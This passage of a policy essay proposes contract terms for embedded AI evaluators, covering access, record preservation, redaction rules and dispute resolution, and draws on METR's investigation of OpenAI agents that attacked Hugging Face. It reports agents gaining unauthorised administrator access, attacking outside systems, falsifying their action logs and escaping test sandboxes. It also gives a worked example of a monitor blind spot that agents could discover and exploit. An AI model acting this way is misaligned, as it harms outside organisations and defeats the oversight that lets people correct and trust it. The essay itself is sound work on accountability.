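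The way OpenAI selected the transcripts caused even more trouble. It had assembled the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. To check whether anything was missing, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30 percent of the activity.

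For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from the right week that mentioned the board's location. When the investigators tested the combined data, they found that the agents in it accounted for well over 95 percent of activity on the board. Because of gaps in individual transcripts, the investigators could read a little over 90 percent of the activity.

METR had been willing to publish using the smaller set, provided it could describe the gaps. But all the graphs and most of the analysis in the final report rest on data from the third visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of two days, the public would have received an account based on less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but other companies might not invite them back in the same situation.

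The investigators also needed a lot of computing power to read so much material, and they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered with the analysis at first, and the company had to switch them off. An evaluator could have permission to read a million records and still be unable to read them in time, so the contract should treat analysis tools as part of access.

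### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory then, and the second because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Both reasons are sensible, but the investigators had no mandate to check the first. OpenAI had also said in a public talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

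METR had wanted to go further. In a post on 28 July, the day before the agreement, it described what investigators would need after an incident of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data with AI classifiers to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

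At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and eventually most of the transcripts. It did not get access to the model, and the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not why training had produced agents that would do it. METR accepts that a narrow first investigation can be useful because it gives the public basic facts sooner. A contract could provide for a quick factual report followed by a longer study of the cause.

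### Terms for the next incident

The Hugging Face investigation suggests five contract terms: a deadline for entry, a duty to preserve records, a signed statement of how complete the data are, a right to extend the visit, and a right to return and check the final draft. They could read as follows:

> If a model reaches a system it had no permission to use, the Company will notify the Evaluator within two days of discovering this and admit the Evaluator's team within five working days of the discovery. Within 24 hours of the discovery, the Company will copy all relevant transcripts, logs, messages and checkpoints to storage that its AI agents cannot alter, and it will keep them for at least 12 months. It may disable a model involved in the incident but may not delete it. With each set of data, a senior employee will sign a statement explaining how the Company selected the records, what it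 left out, and what it knows to be missing. The Evaluator may test this statement against a random sample. If important records arrive late, or a sample shows that they are materially incomplete, the Evaluator may extend its visit by up to ten working days. The Evaluator may return for one day to check its final draft against the records.

In this case, a deadline of five working days from OpenAI's public disclosure would have brought the investigators in only one day earlier. Preservation would have helped more, since an immediate copy of the message board would have removed most of the doubt about later tampering. The deadline is more useful against a company that wants to finish its own investigation and publish its own version first.

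Paragraph 3 matters most because OpenAI's first set of transcripts was not obviously incomplete. OpenAI confirmed that the transcripts were unredacted, but that didn't rule out hundreds of others being missing. With a signed description of the search, METR would have seen the problem on the first evening. Paragraph 5 deals with a smaller problem. METR added some examples to its report after leaving OpenAI's premises and had to admit that it couldn't fully confirm them.

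The evaluator could spend the first week after an attack reading the records and leave most interviews until later, since companies could reasonably object that their best engineers are busy that week. METR's experience suggests that interrupting them is worthwhile, because its questions led OpenAI to discover how incomplete OpenAI's own selection was.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic has had similar incidents. In early October, Tom's Guide reported that Claude models had escaped from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, reached the open internet and entered the real systems of outside organisations. METR was already investigating, but it is unclear from press coverage when Anthropic and METR agreed to the investigation, which records METR can use and when it will report.

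The broader terms Anthropic announced on 15 October look favourable. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists incidents among the subjects on which METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. However, METR began this investigation before the announcement, so it may have started with less access. METR could help readers compare the two companies by publishing the dates when Anthropic discovered each incident, gave the investigators access and provided the last of the data.

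### Access to models, records and people

Evaluators often grade access by how far they can see inside a model. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the model's raw chain of thought. White-box access extends to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and to its internal calculations. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have white-box access because a model that recognises tests can give misleading answers. White-box access carries the greatest risk of theft, so companies will accept it most readily when a model is far more capable than its predecessor or a deployment decision depends on the result.

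An embedded evaluator also needs to see the organisation around the model. Infobae describes a three-tier system at Anthropic that takes this into account. SecureBio's narrow reviews are in the lowest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information, and those in the top tier also get access equivalent to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. The table compares METR's terms with three arrangements at OpenAI.

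| Evaluator and host | Models and records | People and working conditions | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, review of monitoring, July–August | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff; escorts on site; OpenAI devices that never left the premises | CNA |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, privileged legal material or details of model architecture | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk; company computers and office space | Infobae |
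| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, intervention records, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Staff whom OpenAI selects | thezvi, Mother Jones |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests; many old transcripts; safety documentation | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance; OpenAI devices on site | Transluce, Mother Jones |

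Raw chains of thought were especially useful in the Hugging Face investigation. One agent reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which is good evidence that it knew the attack was outside its task. Agents had also falsified parts of the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, according to METR, but they didn't seem to try to falsify their reasoning. An evaluator that received only the action logs would have had the less reliable evidence. The reasoning could become less reliable as models learn more about how companies monitor them, so a contract should cover both action logs and chains of thought.

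Internal messages are harder to get. thezvi notes that OpenAI's assessors have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. These messages record what people thought at the time. If a monitoring system flagged an agent in June and nobody acted, staff interviewed in November may give only a neat explanation in hindsight. A company has good reasons not to open every private conversation to outsiders, but it could give the evaluator access to the channels where staff discuss safety incidents and model deployment decisions.

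OpenAI's control over interviews is a more serious weakness. If the company chooses whom Apollo can interview, Apollo may never meet the engineer who objected to a decision. The contract should let the evaluator choose interviewees by name or role and speak to them without a manager present. The company could still refuse a request, but it should have to give a reason. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR asked to speak to the researchers studying the incident and had fairly detailed conversations with nine of them. That worked because the researchers were forthcoming, which a contract can't guarantee. It can only protect them from punishment for talking.

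Escorts and company-owned devices do less harm to an assessment than their intrusiveness suggests. CNA notes that AI companies worry evaluator staff could take secrets to rivals, and keeping laptops on site is a fairly easy precaution. Having an escort open doors is harmless, but people may speak less frankly if the escort sits in on interviews, so the contract should specify when the escort has to leave.

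The exclusions in METR's agreement with Anthropic are narrow, but the one for model architecture could matter. METR can probably study training transcripts or staff decisions without knowing how Anthropic arranges the layers of its models. An interpretability specialist would find it much harder to work without that knowledge. Companies should therefore fit their exclusions to the evaluator's task instead of copying them from one contract to another.

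### "Employee-like access" and OpenAI's November terms

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable. thezvi welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but concludes the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. They are short, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

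The three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed go further. They regard the announcement as a retreat from the promise and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating over "small improvements to access and scope". He asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment. The three researchers may resent their dismissal, but they also saw OpenAI's work with evaluators more closely than the other critics did.

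In its November announcement, OpenAI says it gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, and that its protocols balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It describes the agreements as a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise in the announcement.

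Access according to need is a reasonable principle, and many employees work under it too. But an employee who notices something strange in a transcript can usually ask a colleague about it that afternoon, while Transluce has to make a formal request, and appeal if OpenAI refuses. Even a few slow replies could use up much of the six-week pilot. The critics are right that these terms fall well short of what Altman promised, though an assessment of one carefully chosen question could still produce important findings.

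Contracts should avoid the phrase "employee-like" because employees' access varies so much, from a receptionist's to a senior alignment researcher's. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessors is better because METR can test it. If one of those assessors can open a folder that METR can't, Anthropic should be able to identify the listed exception that applies.

### When the company refuses a request

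Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Any of these could justify a refusal, but without further limits they could cover almost anything inside an AI company, because nearly every training record is intellectual property and almost any description of a monitoring system could help an attacker.

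A company's judgement that a request is infeasible can change quickly, even though infeasibility sounds like the most objective reason for refusal. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI decided in early August against collecting the broader data that the investigators had proposed because it would take substantial additional time. By 15 August it had supplied a set that was narrower than the proposal but close to complete for the agreed questions. OpenAI probably wasn't being dishonest at first. The work was difficult, and it became more urgent after the investigators had shown how much was missing. A company that refuses a request as infeasible should therefore estimate the time and labour required, and reconsider if the evaluator shows that the gap affects a conclusion.

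If the concern is security or intellectual property, the company could instead offer a less sensitive substitute, such as letting the evaluator read a document on site without copying it, or having an engineer run a search while the evaluator watches. METR did something similar in August, when it worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine almost 19 million entries from the message board's storage that were outside METR's own dataset. It confirmed that the entries did not look like deliberate communication.

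Transluce has secured a useful protection against unreasonable refusals. It will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse, but it knows that readers will find out. Every contract should include this right and set a deadline for answering requests, perhaps two working days for existing records and five for anything that needs new work. Without a deadline, a company could avoid a recorded refusal by never replying.

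### METR's October proposal

Before OpenAI announced its agreements, METR published a proposal for assessing alignment. Mother Jones describes it as an attempt at a comprehensive way to understand the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. To run independent experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. It also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example.

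OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something "less expansive". According to thezvi, METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample from relevant checkpoints and read the run's training transcripts, test transcripts and monitoring records. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and chooses its next experiments. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the scope extremely narrow.

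Calvin has a point, because one run can't show whether a behaviour is common across OpenAI's models, or whether an earlier stage of training caused it. But this is a good run to choose, because a large reinforcement learning run gives models many chances to learn that cheating is rewarded. METR could also learn more from unrestricted access to one run than from a few approved documents about ten runs. When METR finds a problem, the contract should let it trace the problem back through earlier checkpoints or training data. If each step needs a new agreement, METR may find a serious fault and have to stop before finding its cause.

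### What nuclear inspectors can do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, plants must let NRC inspectors examine their records, premises and activities, and on request must provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Plants must give resident inspectors immediate access, equivalent to that of regular employees, once the inspectors have identified themselves and complied with the plant's rules on security, radiation protection and personal safety. Plant staff may not tell others at the site that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

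AI companies could adopt the same approach to security. The rule bases inspectors' access on that of employees, with the same safety precautions, and doesn't require plants to draw up a separate list of what inspectors may see. AI companies could also easily copy the private office, which would make candid interviews more likely than a desk beside an escort.

Apollo's six people can't arrive unannounced, since everybody at OpenAI will know they are in the building, but they can get much of the same benefit by choosing records without warning. On a Tuesday, they could ask for every alert that the monitoring system raised the previous Thursday, and for what staff did about each one. The company would have no time to tidy up its response. The company should also keep these inspection plans away from its own AI agents, because a model that can read a plan may behave better during the inspection.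 Not For Private Gain recounts that agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems in July.

AI companies have stronger commercial reasons for secrecy than most power plants, since a rival utility gains little from learning how another plant maintains its pumps. Those reasons justify narrow exceptions, such as Anthropic's for model architecture, but not telling the company in advance which ordinary safety records the evaluator will check. A contract could let the evaluator make two unannounced requests for these records each month and give the company 24 hours to answer each one.

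## Redactions: grounds, marking and appeal

An embedded evaluator with good access will write a draft full of information that the company has never published. Publishing some of it could do harm, while the company may want to hide other parts only because they look bad, and it can be hard to tell which is which. A person familiar with AI companies' past dealings told Reuters that the companies' most closely guarded secrets are sometimes the facts an evaluator needs to assess a model's risk, and that the two sides then argue over what to redact.

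The parties can agree on a procedure for settling disputes over redactions before anyone knows what the evaluator will find. The company names a passage and a ground for removing it. The evaluator accepts the request, contests it or rewrites the passage. If they still disagree, a third person decides. The published text shows readers where text has been removed. The published terms of most agreements so far cover only some of these steps.

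### What six agreements allow

| Review | What the company could remove | What readers learn about removals | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report, 2025 | Anthropic wrote the report and chose the redactions; METR read the full text | METR's opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate | METR |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, February–March 2026 | Any non-public information about itself, which METR could also anonymise | Only removals that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk | METR |
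| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement | CNA |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work | Wording agreed with OpenAI at the gaps, and a summary statement at the top | METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | thezvi |
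| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | Transluce |

The 2025 review differs from the others because METR was checking somebody else's redactions. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of sabotage, and showed METR a small amount of text it intended to remove before publication. Readers therefore got the opinion of an outsider who had seen the missing text and had not chosen to remove it, which none of the later agreements in the table provides.

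The terms have not improved steadily since then. In the same summer, OpenAI let METR and Redwood describe redactions in the Hugging Face report but not in their review of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had a better reason for caution with the monitoring review, which found security flaws. But a sentence such as "OpenAI removed two passages for security reasons" would not help a hacker find anything. METR and Redwood told readers they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

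The evaluators had also agreed to publish only a broad summary of that review, while OpenAI received a full internal report of 61 pages, according to CNA. In such an arrangement, evaluators leave out most of the withheld material before anyone requests a redaction. Readers can't tell whether a finding was left out because it was secret, because it was minor or for lack of space. If a contract provides for a long private report and a short public one, its rules on marking should apply to findings that appear only in the private report.

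The *Frontier Risk Report* let companies remove even more by withdrawing entirely. METR allowed each participant to withdraw silently at any point before that company had approved any non-public information for publication, so a company could have left because it disliked METR's private report about it. The public report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and the option to withdraw may have helped persuade companies to join an untested process. Silent withdrawal would be hard to justify in an embedded evaluation that the company has already announced.

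### Grounds that can justify a removal

"Non-public information" is a poor ground for redaction because it covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, even trivial facts. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter lists narrower grounds, but a contract would still need to define them. The grounds worth including are security, trade secrets, personal data and hazardous information.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* usefully defines a security vulnerability as a flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious actors could exploit to cause concrete harm in the near term, and that has a specific and feasible technical fix. Transluce tells the developer about such flaws before the public. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Under this definition, a hole in a monitoring system would qualify, but a model's habit of lying about its work probably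 would not.

The requirement that a fix exists also suggests that a redaction should end once the company has fixed the flaw, since it then has much less reason to hide the description. Without an expiry date, however, a company could keep the passage secret indefinitely by leaving the flaw unfixed. Google's security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing details. An evaluation contract could use the same period and let the company request one extension if the repair proved difficult.

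American federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The composition of a training dataset could easily meet this definition. The failure rate of a safety test usually wouldn't, because a rival can't build a better model by learning that OpenAI's monitor missed 20 attempts at sabotage. A company that redacts information as a trade secret should have to state in a sentence what a competitor could do with it.

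Personal data causes fewer disputes, since evaluators can usually replace a name with a job title. But a vague title can hide the important part of a finding. If a chief executive overruled the safety team, writing that "a member of staff approved the release" would mislead readers. The contract could protect junior employees' identities while letting the evaluator state the job titles of senior staff who made decisions.

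Hazardous information is material that could help someone cause serious harm, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. The evaluator will often want to remove it even if the company doesn't ask. The company could still misuse this ground for redaction by removing the finding along with the instructions. An evaluator can report that a model gave accurate help with a dangerous laboratory task without publishing what the model said.

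### Embarrassment, liability and bad news

Apollo Research's agreement has the clearest published rule against hiding unfavorable findings. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The word "simply" weakens this protection. Nearly every damaging finding about an internal system contains something confidential, so OpenAI will usually have another reason to request a redaction. According to UA.News, Apollo may publish independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support them.

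A contract could deal with mixed motives by allowing a redaction only if the company would remove the same kind of fact when it was flattering. A company that announces at launch that its monitor catches 99 percent of attacks cannot reasonably call the catch rate a trade secret when an evaluator measures 60 percent. The evaluator can check what the company has already disclosed by reading its earlier safety documents and its executives' interviews. The test will not help with types of information the company has never published, but it should stop the most obvious abuses.

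Legal exposure is a more difficult ground for redaction. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have thought that a court might later read any sentence about the agents' behaviour. If companies expect evaluators' reports to be used against them, they may stop inviting evaluators after serious incidents. METR says this danger influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although it stands by its substantive claims.

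Liability should not be a ground for redaction. Companies incur liability mainly by harming people or breaking rules, so this ground would remove many of the findings that the public most needs. The company can instead protect itself by withholding its lawyers' advice from the evaluator, as Anthropic does. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court similarly held that legal privilege protects employees' communications with company lawyers but not the underlying facts. The contract can also state that the company does not admit a finding merely by allowing its publication. If a law or court order forbids disclosure, the company should identify that law or order.

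### How the company makes a request

Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters, which has seen one. Under such a clause, a company can block a passage by doing nothing. A better clause would let the evaluator publish anything the company has not objected to by the deadline. Companies may worry that a busy reviewer will miss a secret, since publication can't be undone. But they can reduce this risk by assigning enough people to read the draft, whereas an evaluator can't make a company reply.

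Each redaction request should identify the exact words, the ground for removing them, the expected harm and a replacement the company would accept. A named employee with technical knowledge should sign it. When OpenAI reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Lawyers may be able to recognise a trade secret, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation, and redaction rules should exclude that motive.

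A company could remove a whole page to hide one number, or make a small cut that changes the meaning. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model "hid its errors in 14 of 20 tests". If the company removes "of 20", readers can't tell whether the model did this most of the time or rarely. The company should be allowed to remove only what is necessary to prevent the harm that justifies the redaction, and the evaluator should be able to reject any cut that makes the remaining text misleading.

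Companies may also argue, sometimes correctly, that facts which are harmless separately would reveal a secret together. METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. OpenAI may have worried that a competitor could learn from a large collection of its models' reasoning. The quota at least let METR choose the most useful excerpts. But a company could set a quota so low that the evaluator can't show both typical behaviour and important exceptions, so the parties should agree on the number before either has seen the evidence.

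### How the evaluator responds

An evaluator can often reword material that it can't publish verbatim instead of removing it. In the Hugging Face report, METR paraphrased chains of thought that it couldn't quote and put the paraphrases in curly braces. It added angle brackets where it was unsure what the original meant. OpenAI also objected to part of the name that one important agent had given itself, so METR replaced that part with "[big]". Readers can still follow the agent through the report and tell which words are METR's.

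Paraphrasing a model's reasoning loses some of its tone, which can be part of the evidence when an evaluator is studying the model's motives. One agent's raw reasoning on finding the message board began "OH MY GOD!", which clearly showed excitement. In paraphrasing another agent's reasoning, METR wrote only that a discovery "is important". Numbers are easier to rewrite because the evaluator can round them or give a range. OpenAI removed figures about the length of the transcripts, which readers hardly needed, and METR marked the removal in a footnote.

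An evaluator can also accept too many redaction requests. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR admits that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure. The report omits, without noting it, some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good editing, but readers can't check whether METR applied that standard fairly.

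A contract can reduce this pressure by requiring the evaluator to log every redaction, however small. METR would then not have to decide whether recording a minor cut was worth annoying its host. The evaluator's own incentives also need some limits, because it might fill a draft with unnecessary secrets so that it has something to trade away, or blame redactions for a report that was thin to begin with. An itemised log would help readers notice the second problem by showing when a thin report had lost only a few minor details.

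Apollo's terms set a different procedure for information from conversations. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, which is a company statement confirming what the evaluator learned from staff. This rule is reasonable because an engineer speaking informally may be wrong or may be describing last month's system. However, it reverses the usual burden. OpenAI has to justify removing a sentence that Apollo took from a log file, but if Apollo can't independently establish what an employee said, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it.

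Apollo may at least say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The company should also have to choose between "this is false", "we don't know" and "this is true but confidential", because readers would interpret each very differently. If it chooses "true but confidential", the ordinary redaction rules should apply. The published note should leave out the employee's name and team, or staff will soon stop talking to evaluators.

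### When the secret is also the evidence

Suppose a company discovers a training method that makes its models much more capable but also makes their chains of thought a less reliable guide to what they are doing. The method is both a valuable trade secret and the main reason for concern. A similar issue came up in METR's 2025 review, when METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make chains of thought harder to monitor reliably.

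The company has a strong case for keeping the method secret. It can't undo publication, rivals might adopt the method within weeks, and if the method is dangerous, spreading it would make the public less safe. But if an evaluator publishes only a conclusion, readers have to trust the evaluator much as they previously had to trust the company. The evaluator has less reason to mislead them, but it can still make mistakes, and outside researchers can't check the evidence for mistakes if they haven't seen it.

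A less precise description is sometimes enough. The evaluator could write that AI agents made a research team "between two and four times" as productive instead of giving the exact figure and the tasks behind it. This doesn't work well for a training method, because any description detailed enough to explain the risk might also explain how to copy the method.

The parties could instead ask an outsider to vouch for the missing evidence. In 2025, Anthropic told METR how much its effective compute had grown from one model to the next. Effective compute measures the computing power used in training and also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's argument for low risk relied partly on continuity with its earlier models, so a sudden jump would have weakened it. The public never saw the figure, but METR considered its own access to be a degree of accountability for a claim that the public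 could not otherwise assess.

An embedded evaluator could use the same method by asking a second organisation to read the unredacted evidence and publish a paragraph on whether it supports the conclusion. This would have been useful for METR's heavily redacted November report on AI research at Anthropic. A second review takes time and gives another organisation access to confidential material, so it seems worthwhile for a report's main conclusion but probably not for a footnote.

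Secrets in AI tend to lose their value quickly, so the contract could require the company to reconsider each trade-secret redaction every six months, and to release the passage once the company or anyone else has published its substance. Somebody outside the company should keep a copy of the full text. Otherwise, the evaluator may be unable to restore a passage it wrote on a company laptop two years earlier.

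Whatever evidence the company removes, it should not be able to remove the conclusion, the evaluator's judgement of how serious the problem is, or the note that evidence is missing. In the rare cases where even the conclusion would reveal the redacted information, the evaluator should tell the public which question it can't answer openly and give the full answer to the recipients of the unredacted report, such as a board committee.

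Readers can give a finding less weight when the company redacts the evidence for it. This encourages the company to publish more when the finding is reassuring, but lets it benefit from its own redaction when the finding is alarming, because the finding becomes easier to dismiss. The contract should therefore forbid the company from publicly calling a finding unsupported after redacting the evidence for it. The company could still dispute the finding, but it would first have to release the evidence.

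### Who decides a dispute

OpenAI lists dispute resolution among its protocols for embedded assessments. Transluce can escalate a complaint from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its right to approach the committee directly is valuable because an executive can't block a complaint by failing to pass it on.

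Transluce calls the committee independent, and it does have some independence from OpenAI's management. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had a seat on the board of the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, but not on the company's own board. Altman had left the committee in 2024. The committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model, so executives can't easily ignore it.

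But the committee is much closer to OpenAI than an outside arbitrator would be. After the restructuring, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the Foundation held about 26 percent of the company, so its charitable budget depends heavily on OpenAI's success. The committee also oversees the safety work that Transluce is examining. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's alignment tests missed a serious problem in a released model, the committee would be deciding how much of the evidence to show readers who may ask why it allowed the release.

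The last appeal goes to a committee of OpenAI's board, which is independent of the managers who request redactions but not of OpenAI. Transluce's published terms set no deadline for the committee's decision and don't commit OpenAI to following it. Few evaluators would want to appeal to a board committee over one sentence, so OpenAI's executives will probably decide most small disputes.

A better choice would be a neutral expert whom both sides select before the evaluation begins. The expert would need enough technical knowledge to judge claims about training methods, no financial ties to either side or to a rival developer, and a confidentiality agreement. A government testing institute could also do the job because its staff already handle companies' secrets. But the American and British institutes work with OpenAI voluntarily and may be reluctant to rule against a company whose cooperation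 they need.

The expert could use a method from baseball salary disputes, in which each side submits a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them. In a redaction dispute, the company and the evaluator would each submit their preferred wording, and the expert would have to choose one version unchanged. This gives both sides a reason to be moderate, because a company that demanded the removal of a whole page would probably lose to an evaluator that had offered to round a number. The method suits disagreements about how much detail to publish better than disagreements about whether a ground applies, which the expert should decide first. Five working days should be enough for most passages.

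While the expert considers the dispute, the evaluator should publish the rest of the report and mark the passage as contested. The passage itself should stay out, because the evaluator can add it later but can't undo a disclosure. This rule still prevents the company from delaying the whole report by disputing one paragraph.

### Marking the gap

METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of both the *Frontier Risk Report* and the Hugging Face report. In each statement, METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text. If METR can't honestly say this, it issues a "qualified" statement, much as an auditor issues a qualified opinion. Companies have some reason to avoid a qualified statement, since journalists will see it first.

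METR alone decides which removals are important, though, and "important to our conclusions" can refer to what the evaluator concludes or to whether readers can check it. Removing evidence from the public version won't change what the evaluator believes, because the evaluator has read all of it, but it may leave readers unable to check the conclusion. Apollo's terms deal with this better than Transluce's, because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo's wider right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", should also help when readers need more context than a note in the text can provide.

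An itemised list of redactions is the obvious improvement, and it need not take long to write. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato replied to a reader's comment by listing what the public version lacked: specific language from a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. The list seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. Sato added that the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as a formal oversight document. Companies now present embedded evaluations as a form of oversight, so the list should appear in the report itself.

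### Two legal models for a redaction log

The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies, which may withhold material under nine exemptions. When the law professor Robert Vaughn sued for government reports on how agencies managed their staff, the government claimed in general terms that the reports were exempt. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court objected that only the government knew what the documents contained, so Vaughn could not effectively dispute the claim. The court required an itemised list, now called a Vaughn index, that matches each withheld document or passage to an exemption and explains why the exemption applies. The agency has to justify the withholding, and the judge may read the documents privately.

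The Act also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. They must normally mark how much they deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible. Since 2016, agencies have been allowed to withhold exempt material only if they foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. An evaluation contract could copy all of these rules.

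However, agencies usually prepare a Vaughn index only after somebody has sued, and some repeat the same stock explanation throughout. Unlike Vaughn, an evaluator has read the redacted passage and can tell whether a stock explanation is true. It can also add an entry, which a Vaughn index lacks, on how the redaction affects the conclusion.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a faster system. Listed companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, and investors can read them. Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of the SEC's Regulation S-K lets a company leave out terms that are both immaterial and of a type that the company treats as private or confidential. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must mark the contract as redacted in its list of exhibits, put a prominent notice on the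 first page, and insert brackets wherever it has removed something.

Until 2019, companies generally had to apply to the SEC for permission to redact. Now they redact first, and SEC staff can later ask for the full text and the company's reasons. If the staff aren't persuaded, they can ask the company to file a fuller version. This is quick because companies don't have to explain each redaction up front, but it relies on a regulator that can demand the original. Embedded evaluations have no such regulator, so the neutral expert would have to do that job.

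The SEC's materiality rule is much stricter than the terms AI companies have agreed to. A listed company can't redact a material term under this procedure, even a secret one, whereas OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind Apollo's main conclusions. Companies would probably refuse to apply the SEC's rule to all evidence, with some justification, because evidence from an evaluation could help someone attack a computer system and a supply contract rarely does. They have no similar reason to remove a conclusion or a judgement of its severity.

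An evaluation contract could combine the two systems by requiring brackets at every gap and a fuller explanation only where the removal affects a conclusion or makes it harder to check. The parties would then not have to write a full explanation each time they remove an engineer's name. A company may occasionally argue that even the brackets would reveal something, much as US agencies do when they refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. The neutral expert could then approve an unmarked removal, but the summary statement should still include it in the total number of redactions.

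### One finding in three versions

Suppose an evaluator plants 60 attempts at sabotage to test an invented company's monitoring system. Its draft reads:

> The monitor flagged 36 of the 40 sabotage attempts we planted in the sessions it reads. It does not read sessions on the servers that train the company's next model, and it flagged none of the 20 attempts we planted there. Agents can learn from a settings file that the monitor does not read those sessions. We conclude that the monitor would probably miss a model that tampered with its successor.

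The company asks to remove everything after the first sentence, on security grounds. If the evaluator agrees and may not mark the gap, the public will read:

> The monitor flagged 36 of the 40 sabotage attempts that we planted in the sessions it reads.

This is true, but most readers will conclude that the monitor catches 90 percent of sabotage. It caught 60 percent of the attempts, and none on the servers where sabotage might do the most damage. A careful reader might wonder about the words "in the sessions it reads", but could not find out more.

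With a narrower cut and a marker, the evaluator could publish:

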